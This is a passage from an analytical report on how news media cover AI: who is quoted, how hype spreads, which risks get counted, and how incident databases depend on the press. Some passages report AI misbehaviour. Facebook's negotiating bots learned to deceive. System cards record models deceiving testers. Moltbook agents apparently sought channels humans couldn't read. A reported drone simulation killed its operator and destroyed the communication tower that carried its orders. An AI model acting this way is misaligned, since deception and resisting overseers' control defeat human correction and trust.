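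Their results also show that "company source" is a crude category. From July to September 2023, just over half of the business people in the sample spoke as users of the technology or people affected by it, without any special knowledge of how it works. The category includes both the owner of a small firm who answers emails with ChatGPT and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. The German articles also featured many different people rather than a few celebrities. Altman and Elon Musk each accounted for under 3% of the total, and 83% of the individuals appeared only once.

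The American figures are much more lopsided. *Interrogating Mainstream Reporting on Artificial Intelligence* (Barakat, 2024) found that 67% of the people quoted in the New York Times articles it examined, from January to March 2024, worked in the commercial technology industry. Barakat also noticed that the Times tended to call people from the industry "AI experts" but called a Berkeley professor an "outside expert".

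| | Material | What the researchers counted | Companies | Researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brennen and colleagues | Six British outlets, 2018 | Distinct sources | 33% | about 17% |
| Chuan and colleagues | American newspapers, published 2019 | Articles with at least one such source | 65% | 29% |
| Lüders and colleagues | Ten German titles, 2022–2024 | People quoted on text-generating AI | 30% | 30% |
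| Barakat | New York Times, early 2024 | People quoted | 67% | part of the other 33% |

The two American figures are similar, but Chuan's 65% is a share of articles and Barakat's 67% is a share of the people quoted. An article that quotes one executive and three professors counts fully towards Chuan's figure, but adds one person from industry and three outsiders to Barakat's count. Barakat doesn't say how many articles were counted, and at least one was about a lawsuit by Musk's company X against a group that researches online hate, which is only loosely an AI story. Barakat also works for a firm that campaigns on the politics of technology. The true figure for the Times may therefore be lower than 67%, though Barakat's count would have to be very wrong for it to match the German figure.

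Companies were the largest group in Britain and tied with scientists for first place in Germany. Only Barakat's figures give them a majority of the people quoted, and those figures cover the United States, where most of the leading AI companies are based. Reporters understandably quote the local industry more where it is larger, but American coverage also reaches readers elsewhere. *Artificial Intelligence in Brazilian News* (2024), for example, found that American companies featured prominently in Brazil's coverage.

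### From a demonstration video to a headline

The March 2024 launch of Devin, a program that the start-up Cognition advertised as an "AI software engineer", shows how a company's claim becomes news. Loewinger tells the story in *How Tech Journalists Are Fueling the AI Hype Machine*, a 2024 report for the public radio programme On the Media, with help from Julia Angwin, founder of the news organisation Proof News.

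Cognition had raised about $21 million from investors. It released videos in which Devin appeared to complete programming jobs on its own, but most people couldn't try the product. Wired then told readers in a headline to forget chatbots because AI agents (programs that carry out tasks by themselves) were the future. Bloomberg published what Angwin calls a "breathless" article about programmers writing code that would destroy their own jobs.

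The check came from outside the press, when Carl Brown, a programmer with 35 years of experience, tried to do the job shown in one of the videos. It took him 36 minutes. Timestamps in the video showed that Devin had needed more than six hours, including time spent fixing its own errors. Cognition more or less conceded the point, replying on social media that it was still improving the product.

The difference in time matters less than it seems to, since nobody has to sit beside a program for six hours while it works. The errors Devin made itself were a more serious problem, because a viewer could easily mistake them for faults it had found in the customer's code. Brown tested only one video, which is too little to show that Devin was useless, but he did show that a reporter who knew programming, or who phoned someone who did, could have spotted the problem from the company's own evidence.

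Angwin used the case in a New York Times essay against AI hype, and a Wired writer replied that the technology would improve and prove Angwin wrong. Coding agents have improved enormously since then, which supports the Wired writer's prediction about agents. But the video is still no better as evidence of what Devin could do in 2024.

Large companies often add an embargo to this process. They brief selected reporters before a launch, and sometimes let them try the product, on condition that nobody publishes before an agreed time. This gives reporters a few days to understand something complicated, but the terms may stop them from showing the material to an independent expert. A reporter who refuses the terms can start work only after competitors have published. Straight Arrow News' *AI is evolving faster than the news can tell you what's happening* (2026) describes different sites publishing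 very similar stories after each new model, and embargoes help to explain this pattern.

Technology reporters used some of the same formats before the AI boom. Sam Harnett, a former radio reporter whom Loewinger interviewed, studied early coverage of companies such as Uber. Reporters tried the service and described the experience, or interviewed founders and portrayed them as heroes who had overcome obstacles. Harnett argues that even a critical first-person review gives the company free advertising by presenting its product as entirely new. News outlets also repeated Uber's claim that its New York drivers typically earned $90,000 a year. The company later paid nearly $20 million to settle a government complaint that it had exaggerated drivers' earnings.

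### Why newsrooms use what companies offer

The simplest explanation is that newsrooms have too few people who know the subject. In The Objective's *Should journalism have an industry-wide ethics policy for covering artificial intelligence?* (2026), Cade Metz recalls being "essentially the only reporter covering this stuff" at the New York Times when ChatGPT appeared. The Times has one of the largest newsrooms in the world, so most other papers presumably had nobody. Metz compares the spread of AI coverage that followed to the arrival of the internet in the 1990s, when a specialist subject became "part of everyone's beat". Reporters who had never covered AI had to explain it within weeks, and company press offices offer free help with that.

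Newsrooms were short of specialist reporters before ChatGPT. In 2018 Brennen linked the British findings to cuts in specialist reporting, including science and technology journalism. Newsrooms now want more AI coverage, according to *The Case for Journalism on AI*, but working journalists find it hard to take time off to learn the subject. *Artificial Intelligence in Brazilian News* describes reporters who are short of time and rely on public-relations material.

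Frequent product releases also let companies set the timetable, even for reporters who distrust them. Marisa Porto, a journalism professor at the University of North Carolina, told Straight Arrow News that companies introduce new models and features constantly and that the news business rewards whatever is newest. She sees too little later coverage of whether the products worked and whether anyone adopted them. Those stories take months, have no launch date and compete with the next announcement.

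Many editors also treat AI as business news. A business channel has good reason to cover a Google or Microsoft launch, because it may move the company's share price whether or not the product is good. In data that Columbia Journalism Review collected in 2023, the business channel CNBC covered AI chatbots more than any other television station in the comparison. Dandurand and colleagues think business desks are often poorly equipped to investigate AI's social effects, such as inequality.

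Critics tend to overstate how much the pursuit of traffic explains. Paris Martineau, then a reporter at The Information, told Columbia Journalism Review that falling advertising revenue, smaller newsrooms and the need for search traffic all contributed to "breathless" coverage. These pressures encourage outlets to publish more about whatever people are searching for. But frightening stories also attract readers, so traffic alone cannot explain why coverage would favour companies. Professional pride also discourages journalists from flattering companies. Ryan Heath, then at Axios, told Freethink, "There's no accountability in congratulating a company for achieving great AI."

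Dependence on access is the most troubling explanation and the hardest to prove. AI companies decide who interviews their executives and who tries a product early. A reporter who writes harshly about a company may lose those privileges to a rival, so reporters may soften their stories without being asked. Counting a story's sources cannot detect this, because a reporter afraid of losing access and one with only an hour to write may quote the same two executives.

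The companies also influence which published stories people see. Porto points out that Google and Meta, which both build AI, can change which stories appear on their sites. She believes this pressures newsrooms to report quickly and leaves less money for deeper work.

### Company research as news

Besides launching products, companies publish research, including system cards, which describe how a company tested a new model's abilities and dangers. OpenAI published Apollo Research's tests of o1 in a system card, and such results often become news stories of their own.

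Companies also use these documents to publish bad news about their own products. A system card may report that a model deceived its testers or could help someone plan a cyberattack. Safety researchers need these results, and a company that hid them would deserve more criticism than one that published them.

The company also usually chooses which tests to run, how to describe them and when to release the results. An outside evaluator may have done some of the testing, but a reporter can rarely repeat it before the deadline. System cards can run to more than a hundred pages, and the summary at the front is the easiest part to report. In 1958 reporters missed the caution on the last page of Rosenblatt's article, which was much shorter.

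### Licensing deals and lawsuits

Publishers now have financial interests in AI. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, accusing them of using its articles without permission to build their products. Other publishers, including News Corp, The Atlantic and Vox Media, signed agreements in 2024 to sell OpenAI the use of their articles. Digital Content Next, a trade association for publishers, describes deals that put Reuters material in Meta's chatbot and Associated Press news in Google's Gemini app.

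The dispute was still fierce in mid-2026. On 1 June A.G. Sulzberger, the publisher of the New York Times, told a world conference of news executives that big technology companies were stealing the news media's property and undermining democracy. He named Google, Meta and OpenAI, and called on news organisations to resist them together. The Nation (2026) called the muted reaction to the speech surprising, because the executives in the audience had a commercial interest in his cause.

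Licensing deals and lawsuits both create conflicts of interest for publishers. A publisher with a licensing deal benefits if its partner does well and may want to renew the deal, while a publisher that is suing benefits if the public sees AI companies as thieves. Either might also give too much space to copyright, which affects publishers directly, compared with dangers that do not.

Some publishers disclose their ties to AI companies. The New York Times adds a sentence about its lawsuit to articles about OpenAI, and Vox Media's sites mention their agreement with the company and state that their reporting is independent. Readers should have this information, but they can't tell from it whether the tie affected the article. It also covers only the publisher's interest, not the reporter's dependence on the company for interviews.

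There are good reasons to doubt that deals explain why companies supply so much AI news. The British articles date from 2018 and the Canadian ones from 2012 to 2021, before OpenAI had signed any of these agreements. The sums also seem modest for most publishers. According to Reuters Institute data in a February newsletter from Aspen Digital (2026), most publishers around the world expected some income from AI deals, but not enough to change their business. Still, a small payment can matter to a struggling newspaper, and the largest deals are worth far more than the typical one.

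Lawsuits do not obviously reduce AI companies' presence in the news. Barakat's sample begins days after the New York Times sued OpenAI, and two-thirds of the people in it still came from the technology industry. This is weak evidence, because Barakat has no earlier sample for comparison and the Times may have quoted them more critically than before.

None of these source counts shows that a deal or lawsuit changed a newspaper's coverage, and none was designed to test this. A proper test would compare a newspaper's articles about an AI company before and after the two signed a deal, then compare any change with the change at newspapers that signed no such deal. Without the second comparison, a researcher could mistake a general shift in coverage for an effect of the deal.

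### What a reporter can still check

Reporters have a good defense for relying on company sources. When a company announces an unreleased model, its staff may be the only people who have used it. One of the Canadian journalists asked Dandurand and colleagues who could be better placed to discuss AI "than the one who is actually making it".

Sources outside the companies are not necessarily better informed. Of the people Lüders and colleagues could classify as experts, 41% had practical experience of developing AI. Another 25% assessed its consequences, a group that included the novelist John Grisham and the head of a consumer organisation. Only 20% contributed scientific knowledge of how the systems work. These percentages are approximate because the coders' agreement on the categories was low. If a newspaper replaced company sources with outsiders who lack technical knowledge, its readers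 would know no more about whether a product works.

The reply is strongest for questions about how the company built the model and what it intends to do with it. It is much weaker for questions about whether a public claim is true, because a reporter can often test the claim without access to the model. In *UK journalists too influenced by the tech industry*, Brennen advises reporters to ask how the system works, what it does now and which of its abilities are still hypothetical, and to avoid canned quotations.

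In another case from Loewinger, the CBS programme 60 Minutes reported in April 2023 that a Google AI program had taught itself Bengali, a language it "was not trained to know". Margaret Mitchell, who had helped lead Google's AI ethics team, pointed out that Google's public documents listed Bengali text in the training data. The 60 Minutes researchers could have found this before the broadcast by reading the documents or asking someone like Mitchell to check them.

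Television news also repeated OpenAI's claim that GPT-4 had passed the American bar exam with a score in the top 10%. OpenAI had compared GPT-4 with people who sat the exam in February, many of whom had failed it before. About a year later, a researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology published a paper calculating that GPT-4 would rank at about the 48th percentile among people who had passed. Angwin calls this a debunking, and the top-10% claim was misleading, but a score near the middle of newly qualified lawyers is still a comfortable pass. Any reporter could have asked OpenAI which comparison group it had used on the day it made the claim.

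Some claims, such as a company's report of a result from an internal model, are hard to check in any of these ways. The reporter can still ask who chose the tasks, how many attempts failed, whether anyone outside the company has repeated the test and when others will have access to the model. If the company refuses to answer, the reporter can say so in the article. The reporter can also return to the claim once the public can use the model, which is the follow-up story Porto finds missing.

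Angwin would go further and have journalists avoid predictions, since their role is "to assess the present and the recent past". That rule is sound for product launches, but if journalists applied it to everything, they would not cover loss of control over AI until it had happened, which is the kind of neglect that worries Hashim. Reporters can still ask forecasters what evidence would change their minds and check how their earlier predictions turned out.

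## Which AI risks get reported, and which are left out?

Accurate, well-sourced AI news may still contain a great deal about deepfakes and almost nothing about people who come to depend on a chatbot. To find out which dangers get reported, researchers have to sort stories by the harm they describe. The most detailed attempt is *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025), which used a language model because there were far too many articles for the researchers to read.

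### How a language model sorted 36,793 harms

The researchers searched GDELT, a database that logs online news around the world, for 40 terms such as "chatbot", "deepfake" and "predictive policing". They looked for English-language articles from the United States, the United Kingdom, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa, published between January 2022 and October 2024. After dropping press-release services and similar sites, they had about 178,000 links. Their software could download only 31,252 articles, because the rest had disappeared or were behind paywalls and sign-up pages.

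OpenAI's GPT-4o then identified 20,935 articles that described an effect of an AI system, good or bad. It summarised each negative effect in a sentence, which produced a list of 36,793 harms from 12,385 articles. About 40% of all the AI articles therefore mentioned at least one actual or predicted harm. Finally, GPT-4o put each harm into "other" or one of seven categories from the MIT AI Risk Repository, which combines 56 earlier lists of AI risks.

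The researchers compared the model's work with their own reading. They looked at the summaries for 50 articles and found fault with two. To test the sorting, they categorised 300 harms by hand and calculated an F1 score for each category:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

Here $P$ is the share of the model's assignments to a category that were correct, and $R$ is the share of harms belonging in that category that the model assigned to it. A perfect score is 1. GPT-4o averaged 0.90 across the categories, and its lowest score was 0.76, for "human-computer interaction".

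That category covers over-reliance on AI, unsafe use of it, and loss of human agency, which means people handing important decisions to software or feeling less able to direct their own lives. The MIT list puts AI systems that escape human control in a separate category, "AI system safety, failures and limitations".

### What the six countries' outlets reported

The table gives the percentage of harm-reporting articles that mention each kind of risk. The columns add up to more than 100% because one article can mention several risks. The last column pools all 12,385 articles.

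| | US | UK | India | Australia | Israel | South Africa | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Socioeconomic and environmental | 37 | 37 | 29 | 35 | 25 | 45 | 36 |
| Malicious actors and misuse | 31 | 38 | 35 | 39 | 35 | 33 | 33 |
| Discrimination and toxicity | 20 | 21 | 16 | 20 | 26 | 24 | 20 |
| System safety, failures and limitations | 20 | 19 | 15 | 14 | 21 | 18 | 19 |
| Misinformation | 20 | 18 | 16 | 22 | 15 | 19 | 19 |
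| Privacy and security | 14 | 15 | 16 | 17 | 19 | 15 | 15 |
| Human-computer interaction | 9 | 11 | 8 | 9 | 6 | 8 | 9 |

Over-reliance and loss of agency were the least reported harms in every country. The model's sorting errors probably don't explain this. Its score of 0.76 could mean, at worst, that it missed about four in ten of these harms and never added a false one. Correcting for that would raise their pooled share to roughly 15%, level with privacy and still far below misuse. But the test sample can't have contained many of these harms, so the score itself is uncertain.

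The ranking also depends on how broad each category is. "Socioeconomic and environmental" includes job losses, inequality, the devaluing of creative work, concentrated power, the race between developers, weak regulation and pollution, while "Human-computer interaction" has only two subcategories. GPT-4o had to assign each harm to a single category. If a chatbot encouraged a user to self-harm, GPT-4o could reasonably have put that under "toxicity", which covers harmful advice. The 9% is therefore not a full measure of reported harm to chatbot users.

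Allaham and colleagues suggest that South African coverage of discrimination may reflect the legacy of apartheid, and that Israeli coverage may reflect regional conflict. Another possible explanation is that both samples are small and each comes mostly from one newspaper. The Daily Maverick published 72% of the 206 South African articles, and the Jerusalem Post published 71% of the 266 Israeli ones. Differences between countries may therefore be differences between newspapers. Almost two-thirds of all the articles came from the United States, so the pooled figures mostly describe American news.

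Leaving out paywalled articles may matter less than it seems, since the software still retrieved 503 articles from the Washington Post and 366 from the New York Times. The choice of outlets is a bigger problem. More than a third of the American articles came from six business publications (Forbes, Fortune, Business Insider, CNBC, Benzinga and Fox Business), so economic harms were likely to come first.

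### Left- and right-leaning American outlets

For the American articles, the researchers used political ratings from the website Media Bias Fact Check. Outlets rated "right" reported misuse more often than those rated "left" (43% of articles against 36%), as well as discrimination and toxicity (36% against 25%). Right-rated outlets mentioned socioeconomic and environmental harms less often (26% against 37%). Both groups reported misinformation about equally often.

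Right-wing outlets reported more discrimination, including complaints that Google's Gemini had drawn America's founding fathers as people of colour and that ChatGPT's answers were skewed against conservatives. Left-wing outlets reported that mortgage software rejected applicants of colour, and that police had arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, after face-recognition software wrongly identified her as a carjacking suspect. GPT-4o put all of these in the same category, so a rise in the number of articles on "discrimination" can reflect reports of opposite injustices.

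Left-wing and right-wing outlets also covered system safety differently. Left-wing outlets wrote about unreliable chatbots whose safeguards users could easily break, while right-wing outlets wrote about loss of control and the annihilation of humankind.

About a quarter of the roughly 460 articles in the right-wing sample come from NewsBusters, a site whose purpose is to expose liberal bias in the media. Complaints about biased chatbots fit that purpose, so these figures are a poor guide to conservative journalism as a whole. The "right-centre" group, which had the highest share of socioeconomic harms at 40%, is almost entirely Forbes, Fortune and Fox Business. Its focus on economic harm probably reflects these outlets' business coverage more than their politics.

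### The same kind of news under other headings

Earlier in 2025, the same three researchers published *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, a study of 27 countries. They again used English-language articles from GDELT from January 2022 to October 2024, and found 47,731 harms in 16,312 articles. But they started with a different list of risks, drawn from government and company policies, and added categories for harms that didn't fit it.

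| | Share of articles |
|---|---|
| Societal | 50.6% |
| Legal and rights-related | 32.9% |
| Cognitive | 14.2% |
| Content safety | 8.3% |
| Existential | 7.2% |
| Environmental | 1.9% |

Environmental harm ranks last here, but in the later six-country study it belongs to the category that ranked first. The earlier study suggests that newspapers hardly mentioned AI's use of electricity and water, while someone who read only the later one might conclude that they were preoccupied with it.

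Over-reliance, by contrast, ranks higher here because the researchers grouped it with emotional harm, distorted body image and the loss of human creativity as "cognitive" risks, which come third. In North America, right-wing outlets had the largest share of articles on "societal" risks, at 59%, although the later study found that they neglected socioeconomic risks. The two results are compatible, since "societal" risks also include political manipulation and fake news, which count as misuse in the MIT list.

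GPT-4o sorted harms much less accurately in this study, with an average F1 score of 0.60. The researchers therefore kept the six categories in which it found at least 70% of the relevant harms and dropped the other six, including risks related to power and to AI governance. The table ranks only the categories they kept, so it may leave out some that were common in the news. A category's total can still be roughly right when many individual labels are wrong, because missed harms and false additions partly cancel out.

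The weak form of the distraction thesis is that extinction gets too much coverage. About 7% of the articles that reported any harm mentioned extinction, loss of control or a similar catastrophe, compared with 13.6% for privacy and 13.0% for discrimination. By this count existential risk did not dominate the news, even though the period includes the alarm of 2023. Critics who worry about the environment have a better case, since existential risk appeared almost four times as often as environmental harm. But a magazine cover about human extinction counts the same as a sentence near the bottom of a business story, so these figures can't show which risks readers noticed most.

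Right-wing outlets mentioned existential risk in 9.1% of their articles and left-wing outlets in 6.8%, a modest gap. Some of the more striking regional figures are based on very few articles. In Oceania, Allaham and colleagues found existential risk in 23.1% of right-wing articles and societal risk in 61.5%, which would match three and eight articles out of 13.

### When the story is a law: Spain and the EU AI Act

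Legislation gives reporters a reason to cover risks that have produced no dramatic event. *Multifocal analysis of narratives and representations of the European AI Act* (Meneses-Fernández and Chinea Rodríguez, 2026) examined 306 items about the European Union's AI law, published in El País, El Mundo, El Español and elDiario between January 2020 and August 2024. The study counted passages rather than articles and marked each passage with its themes and tones.

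Risk was the most common theme, appearing in 488 of 3,965 coded passages, about twice as many as benefits. Among more specific topics, data and privacy appeared in 277 passages, biometric technology such as face recognition in 206, bias in 199 and effects on employment in 135. Mental injury appeared in 52, and existential or philosophical risk in 32.

This order largely follows the law, which restricts biometric surveillance and sets rules for systems that could violate people's rights. Reporters covering its progress through the European institutions naturally described the risks legislators were arguing about. Such coverage can inform voters about a dull but important danger, but it may leave out risks the bill doesn't address.

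Corporate lobbying featured in 79 passages and digital-rights activism in 62, and the two seldom appeared together. Meneses-Fernández and Chinea Rodríguez conclude that coverage favoured the lobbyists' perspective. That doesn't follow from the counts, because a passage exposing a company's attempt to weaken the law would also count as one about lobbying. The differences between newspapers are more informative. elDiario often quoted groups such as European Digital Rights, while El Español mentioned none.

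Very few passages explained the law. Only 49 had an educational tone, compared with 1,094 that were critical and 1,056 that were positive, so readers could learn that the law was historic or inadequate without learning how it worked. The exact figures may be unreliable, because the coders reached 100% agreement only after discussing their disagreements, but the gap is very large.

### Incident databases depend on the news

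Policymakers who want to know which AI systems are causing harm often turn to databases of AI incidents. The best-known are the AI Incident Database, which collects reports submitted by volunteers, and the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries. The OECD has presented its monitor as "an evidence base for effective AI policy".

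The OECD's AI incident monitor depends on journalists because it finds incidents in news articles. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a commercial service processes more than 150,000 news articles a day and groups those about the same event. Language models examine around 1,000 AI-related events a day and keep about 10. Anti-Corruption Report's *From CEO Deepfakes to AI Slop, AI Incident Tracking Ramps Up* gives a similar rate, about 330 reports a month in 2025.

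The system describes each event using three articles, preferring highly ranked outlets in each country. Its models label the event an "incident" if AI caused harm and a "hazard" if it plausibly could. They then check the label against the individual articles and adopt the most common one. If two of three articles describe harm that might have happened, the event becomes a hazard, even if the third reports an injury.

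Volunteers also filter which harms enter the AI Incident Database. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) describes how a single prolific contributor often supplies most of the reports on an incident. One contributor stopped searching when new articles no longer added anything or when time ran out. The number of reports on an incident is therefore a bad measure even of press attention.

This makes gaps in reporting self-reinforcing. If no journalist reports a harm, it doesn't enter the database. An official who consults the database then has no reason to investigate the harm, so journalists have no inquiry to report. The same gaps can affect research. For the six-country study, Allaham and colleagues took 31 of their 40 search terms from New York Times articles and the other nine from articles in the AI Incident Database, so the study could miss harms that reporters described in other words.

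Some harms are especially likely to go missing:

- Slow harms have no date on which they happened. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) points out that databases define an incident as a single event, which rules out damage that accumulates. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, gives growing dependency and subtle persuasion as examples. None of those incidents included a child's own account.
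- People may hide what they did. Students and employees who use AI against the rules rarely tell a reporter.
- Victims may not know which company to blame. More than a third of incidents since 2023 involved an unknown developer, according to Booth (2026), in *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms*, an article for TIME. When a scam circulates on Facebook, reporters can name Meta but usually not the program that made the fake video.
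- Incidents outside the English-speaking press, or at obscure companies, attract less notice. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which compares incidents with what companies disclose to investors, warns that large English-speaking AI companies are over-represented.

The databases are still useful because journalists can report failures that companies have reasons to keep quiet. Daniel Atherton, an editor at the AI Incident Database, told Booth that news remains one of the best public sources on AI's harms, but stressed that reporters find only a fraction of those harms.

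### A falling share can hide a rising number

The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (February 2026) divides the reports in the OECD's monitor into 14 themes, including synthetic media, child safety, cyberattacks, privacy and health, and tracks each theme's share of the total. Some shares rose over time, some rose and fell intermittently, and others declined.

A declining share is easy to misread. These numbers are invented:

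| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy | 100 (10%) | 180 (6%) |
| Deepfakes | 200 (20%) | 1,200 (40%) |
| All other themes | 700 (70%) | 1,620 (54%) |
| Total | 1,000 | 3,000 |

Reports about privacy rose by 80%, but their share fell from 10% to 6% because the total number of reports tripled. A theme's share falls whenever its reports grow more slowly than the total. An official who saw only the shares might decide that privacy was a shrinking problem and move staff elsewhere.

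Raw counts of incidents can also be misleading. At a conference in January 2026, the OECD (2026) reported that the number of AI incidents was increasing but remained a stable proportion of all the AI-related events its system detected. Much of the increase may reflect the growth of AI news, or people may be using AI more and suffering more harm as a result. The stable proportion can't separate these explanations, because it is one count of news divided by another.

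### Measuring harm without the news

Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, borrow from epidemiology to deal with this problem. They identify three things that a count of incidents mixes together, and the relationship can be written as:

$$\text{reports} = E \times h \times p$$

The number of reported harms is $E \times h \times p$, where $E$ is exposure, the number of occasions on which harm could occur, $h$ is the rate of harm on each occasion, and $p$ is the chance that someone reports a harm that has happened. If reports double, any of the three could have doubled. To show that a risk is under-reported, a researcher needs an estimate of the actual harm, $E \times h$, from a source other than the news. Dividing the number of reports by that estimate gives $p$.

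Good sources exist for some risks. Mengesha and colleagues mention official filings on vehicle crashes, registries of drug side effects and online platforms' published reports about themselves. In another invented example, filings list 400 crashes involving driverless cars, of which journalists covered 100, and a survey implies 50,000 frauds with cloned voices, of which journalists covered 50. A crash would then be 250 times as likely as a fraud to be covered by journalists.

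An official who saw the comparison would have reason not to treat the two news counts as measures of the two problems. It wouldn't prove that editors had chosen badly, because readers don't want 50,000 articles about similar frauds, and a fatal crash deserves more space than a small theft.

When no single source is complete, Mengesha and colleagues combine partial ones, such as census data and surveys of scam victims. If that isn't possible, they ask experts for a plausible range, and they give no estimate if the top of the range is more than 100 times the bottom. Measuring slow harms, such as dependence on a chatbot, would probably require surveying the same people repeatedly, because the harm may be visible only as a change over months.

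Compulsory reporting would help, but existing rules are narrow. The EU's law requires companies to report serious incidents involving certain systems, but does not require the authorities to publish the reports. California's law covers only a handful of leading developers and only extreme events, including loss of control. It keeps the reports from the public. A similar New York law applies from 2027. As of May 2026, no other jurisdiction had a reporting requirement specific to AI.

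This method can't show how many stories the risk of extinction deserves, because there is no past harm to count. An editor has to judge the forecasts, along with evidence such as safety tests and near misses.

### Harm to chatbot users in 2025 and 2026

Both studies by Allaham and colleagues stop in October 2024. Booth reports that in 2025 the AI Incident Database recorded more incidents in the human-computer interaction category, including cases of "ChatGPT psychosis", in which a user develops delusions during long conversations with the chatbot. Reports of AI-generated misinformation and of discrimination fell, even though the database's total for the year had passed that of 2024 by October. Reports of misuse, especially scams and disinformation, had grown the most, to eight times their 2022 level. A language model had sorted these incidents too, and its developers had not yet fully validated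 it.

A narrower count supports the same conclusion. Mengesha and colleagues searched the database for cases in which chatbots encouraged, or failed to discourage, suicide or self-harm among American users. They found two entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025.

The sixfold increase overstates the growth in reported victims. Both entries from 2024 concern individual suicides. Of the 12 from 2025, six concern individual cases of suicide, self-harm or suicidal thoughts, three describe safety tests in which researchers provoked dangerous answers, and three concern many users at once. Individual cases therefore tripled, from two to six. Lawsuits by bereaved families and news stories about such deaths continued into 2026, but these counts end with 2025.

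Lawsuits may be part of the reason coverage grew, because a court filing gives reporters a date, a named victim and often extracts from the conversations. A chatbot's influence on a user over thousands of messages is otherwise hard to report as news. Dependence that ends in neither a death nor a lawsuit is still unlikely to appear in the databases.

The 12 entries also show that a count of news stories can fall far short of the number of harmful conversations. Mengesha and colleagues estimated that the entries represented between 10,014 and 110,025 such conversations. Almost all of these must come from the three entries about many users, one of which relies on a statement OpenAI made about its own users. Journalists could report that statement, but only OpenAI had the conversations needed to produce it.

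## Where has reporting misjudged what AI can do?

Researchers who count the tones, sources and risks in AI coverage rarely check whether the articles were accurate. Checking takes longer because someone has to compare each report with the paper, speech or test behind it. Four well-known episodes are documented well enough to make that comparison. Reporters twice made AI seem more dangerous than the evidence allowed, once presented a real result without its context, and once mistook disappointing products for a general slowdown in AI progress. These episodes are famous because something went wrong, so they can't show how often reporters make such mistakes.

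### Facebook's chatbots, 2017

Facebook announced on 14 June 2017 that its researchers had taught chatbots to negotiate. Two bots had to divide a few books, hats and balls, which were worth different amounts to each bot. If they failed to agree, neither scored any points.

*Deal or No Deal* (Lewis, Yarats and colleagues, 2017) describes how a bot first learned to imitate people from 5,808 human negotiations. It then practised against a second bot, and a reward for good deals reinforced whatever wording had led to them. When both bots learned from this practice, they drifted away from English, because the reward depended only on the deal. The researchers therefore let only one bot learn, and gave it an update from the human examples after every four updates from practice. The paper mentions the drift only in passing, and the researchers had dealt with it before anyone outside Facebook read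 about it.

A month later, the design magazine Co.Design wrote about the drift under the headline "AI is Inventing Languages Humans Can't Understand. Should We Stop It?" Its reporter, Mark Wilson, had interviewed the researchers and correctly explained that they went back to English because they wanted bots that could talk to people. The article also printed part of an odd exchange in which one bot wrote "I can can I I everything else".

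On 29 July the website Inquisitr combined the bots' exchange with comparisons to the Terminator films. Tech Times linked to Inquisitr, the news agency IANS cited Tech Times, and most of the Indian outlets that ran the story took it from IANS. This timeline is by the Indian fact-checking site BOOM and appears in Newslaundry's *How the story of Facebook “shutting” its AI after bots invent own* (2017). In Britain the Sun asked "Are machines taking over?", and Australia's Seven News spoke of an "artificial intelligence emergency", according to The Register's *Facebook pulls plug on language-inventing chatbots* (2017).

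On 31 July 2017, the Independent opened an article by reporting that Facebook "has shut down two artificial intelligences", wording preserved in a repost that day on the robotics site Robohub (Kirkpatrick, 2017). The amended article, *Facebook's artificial intelligence robots shut down after they start talking* (The Independent, 2017), instead opens by saying that Facebook abandoned an experiment. A note at the end explains that the programs "were not doing the work required" and that the researchers were not afraid of the results, but the headline still says the robots were shut down.

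The claim that the bots were "shut down" is partly true. Mike Lewis, the paper's lead author, told Snopes that there had been no panic and that the project was continuing, but he also said "we stopped those experiments" in which the bots had abandoned ordinary English. Wilson told BOOM that reprogramming a bot probably means turning it off briefly. But reporters got the reason wrong. Researchers routinely stop programs that aren't doing what they want, and Lewis objected that by this standard every AI researcher "shuts down AI" whenever they stop a job on a machine.

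Lipton called the treatment of this story "sensationalised crap". The late-July reporters mostly copied one another instead of reading Facebook's post or the paper. Both had been free to read for six weeks, and a sentence in either would have corrected the story. IANS placed the incident a few days after a public quarrel about AI between Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, but that quarrel took place on 24 and 25 July, more than a month after Facebook had described the fix.

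The paper contained a finding more relevant to AI risk than the bots' shorthand for counting balls. The bots sometimes feigned interest in an item they did not need, so that they could later give it up as a concession. Lewis and colleagues wrote that they had "learnt to deceive without any explicit human design". The bots were only bargaining over items such as hats, and the deception was far less serious than fraud. Most of the people who negotiated with them online did not realise that they were dealing with a machine. The Independent did mention the feigned interest, near the end of its article.

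A similar story spread in early 2026 about Moltbook, a social network where AI agents post and people may only read. Some agents seemed to be asking for encrypted channels that people couldn't read, and a science website wrote of a threatened "total purge" of humanity. Dhruv Batra, one of the 2017 Facebook researchers and now co-founder of an AI agent company, saw the same mistake again. "We want to see another being," he told Kahn (2026) in *In Moltbook hysteria, former top Facebook researcher sees echoes of 2017 panic*.

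The two cases had different causes. Facebook's bots changed their wording because the reward allowed it, whereas the models behind Moltbook's agents were no longer learning from what they did. Kahn thinks the agents were probably imitating science fiction and the way people talk on sites like Reddit. Their training data no doubt also included coverage of the 2017 bots. One researcher investigated the three most popular screenshots of agents discussing private channels, traced two to people marketing AI messaging apps, and found that the third showed a post that did not exist.

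Kahn sees some basis for the underlying worry, since agents that learn together by trial and error might well develop codes that people struggle to read. But Moltbook's users had a more immediate problem, an unsecured database in which the security firm Wiz had found 35,000 email addresses and 1.5 million of the keys that programs use to get into online accounts.

### The drone that killed its operator, 2023

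At a London conference in late May 2023, Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI testing, described a drone that earned points for destroying missile sites. "We were training it in simulation," he said. According to Hamilton, the drone killed its human operator because the operator sometimes told it not to fire. After the trainers made it lose points for killing the operator, it destroyed the tower the operator used to communicate with it.

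The Royal Aeronautical Society, which hosted the conference, published these remarks in a summary that called the episode a "simulated test". Vice reported them on 1 June under the headline "AI-Controlled Drone Goes Rogue, Kills Human Operator in USAF Simulated Test". Fox News used the headline "US military AI drone simulation kills operator before being told it is ...". The Irish Times (2023), however, put "reportedly" in its headline, which signalled that the paper had not confirmed the story.

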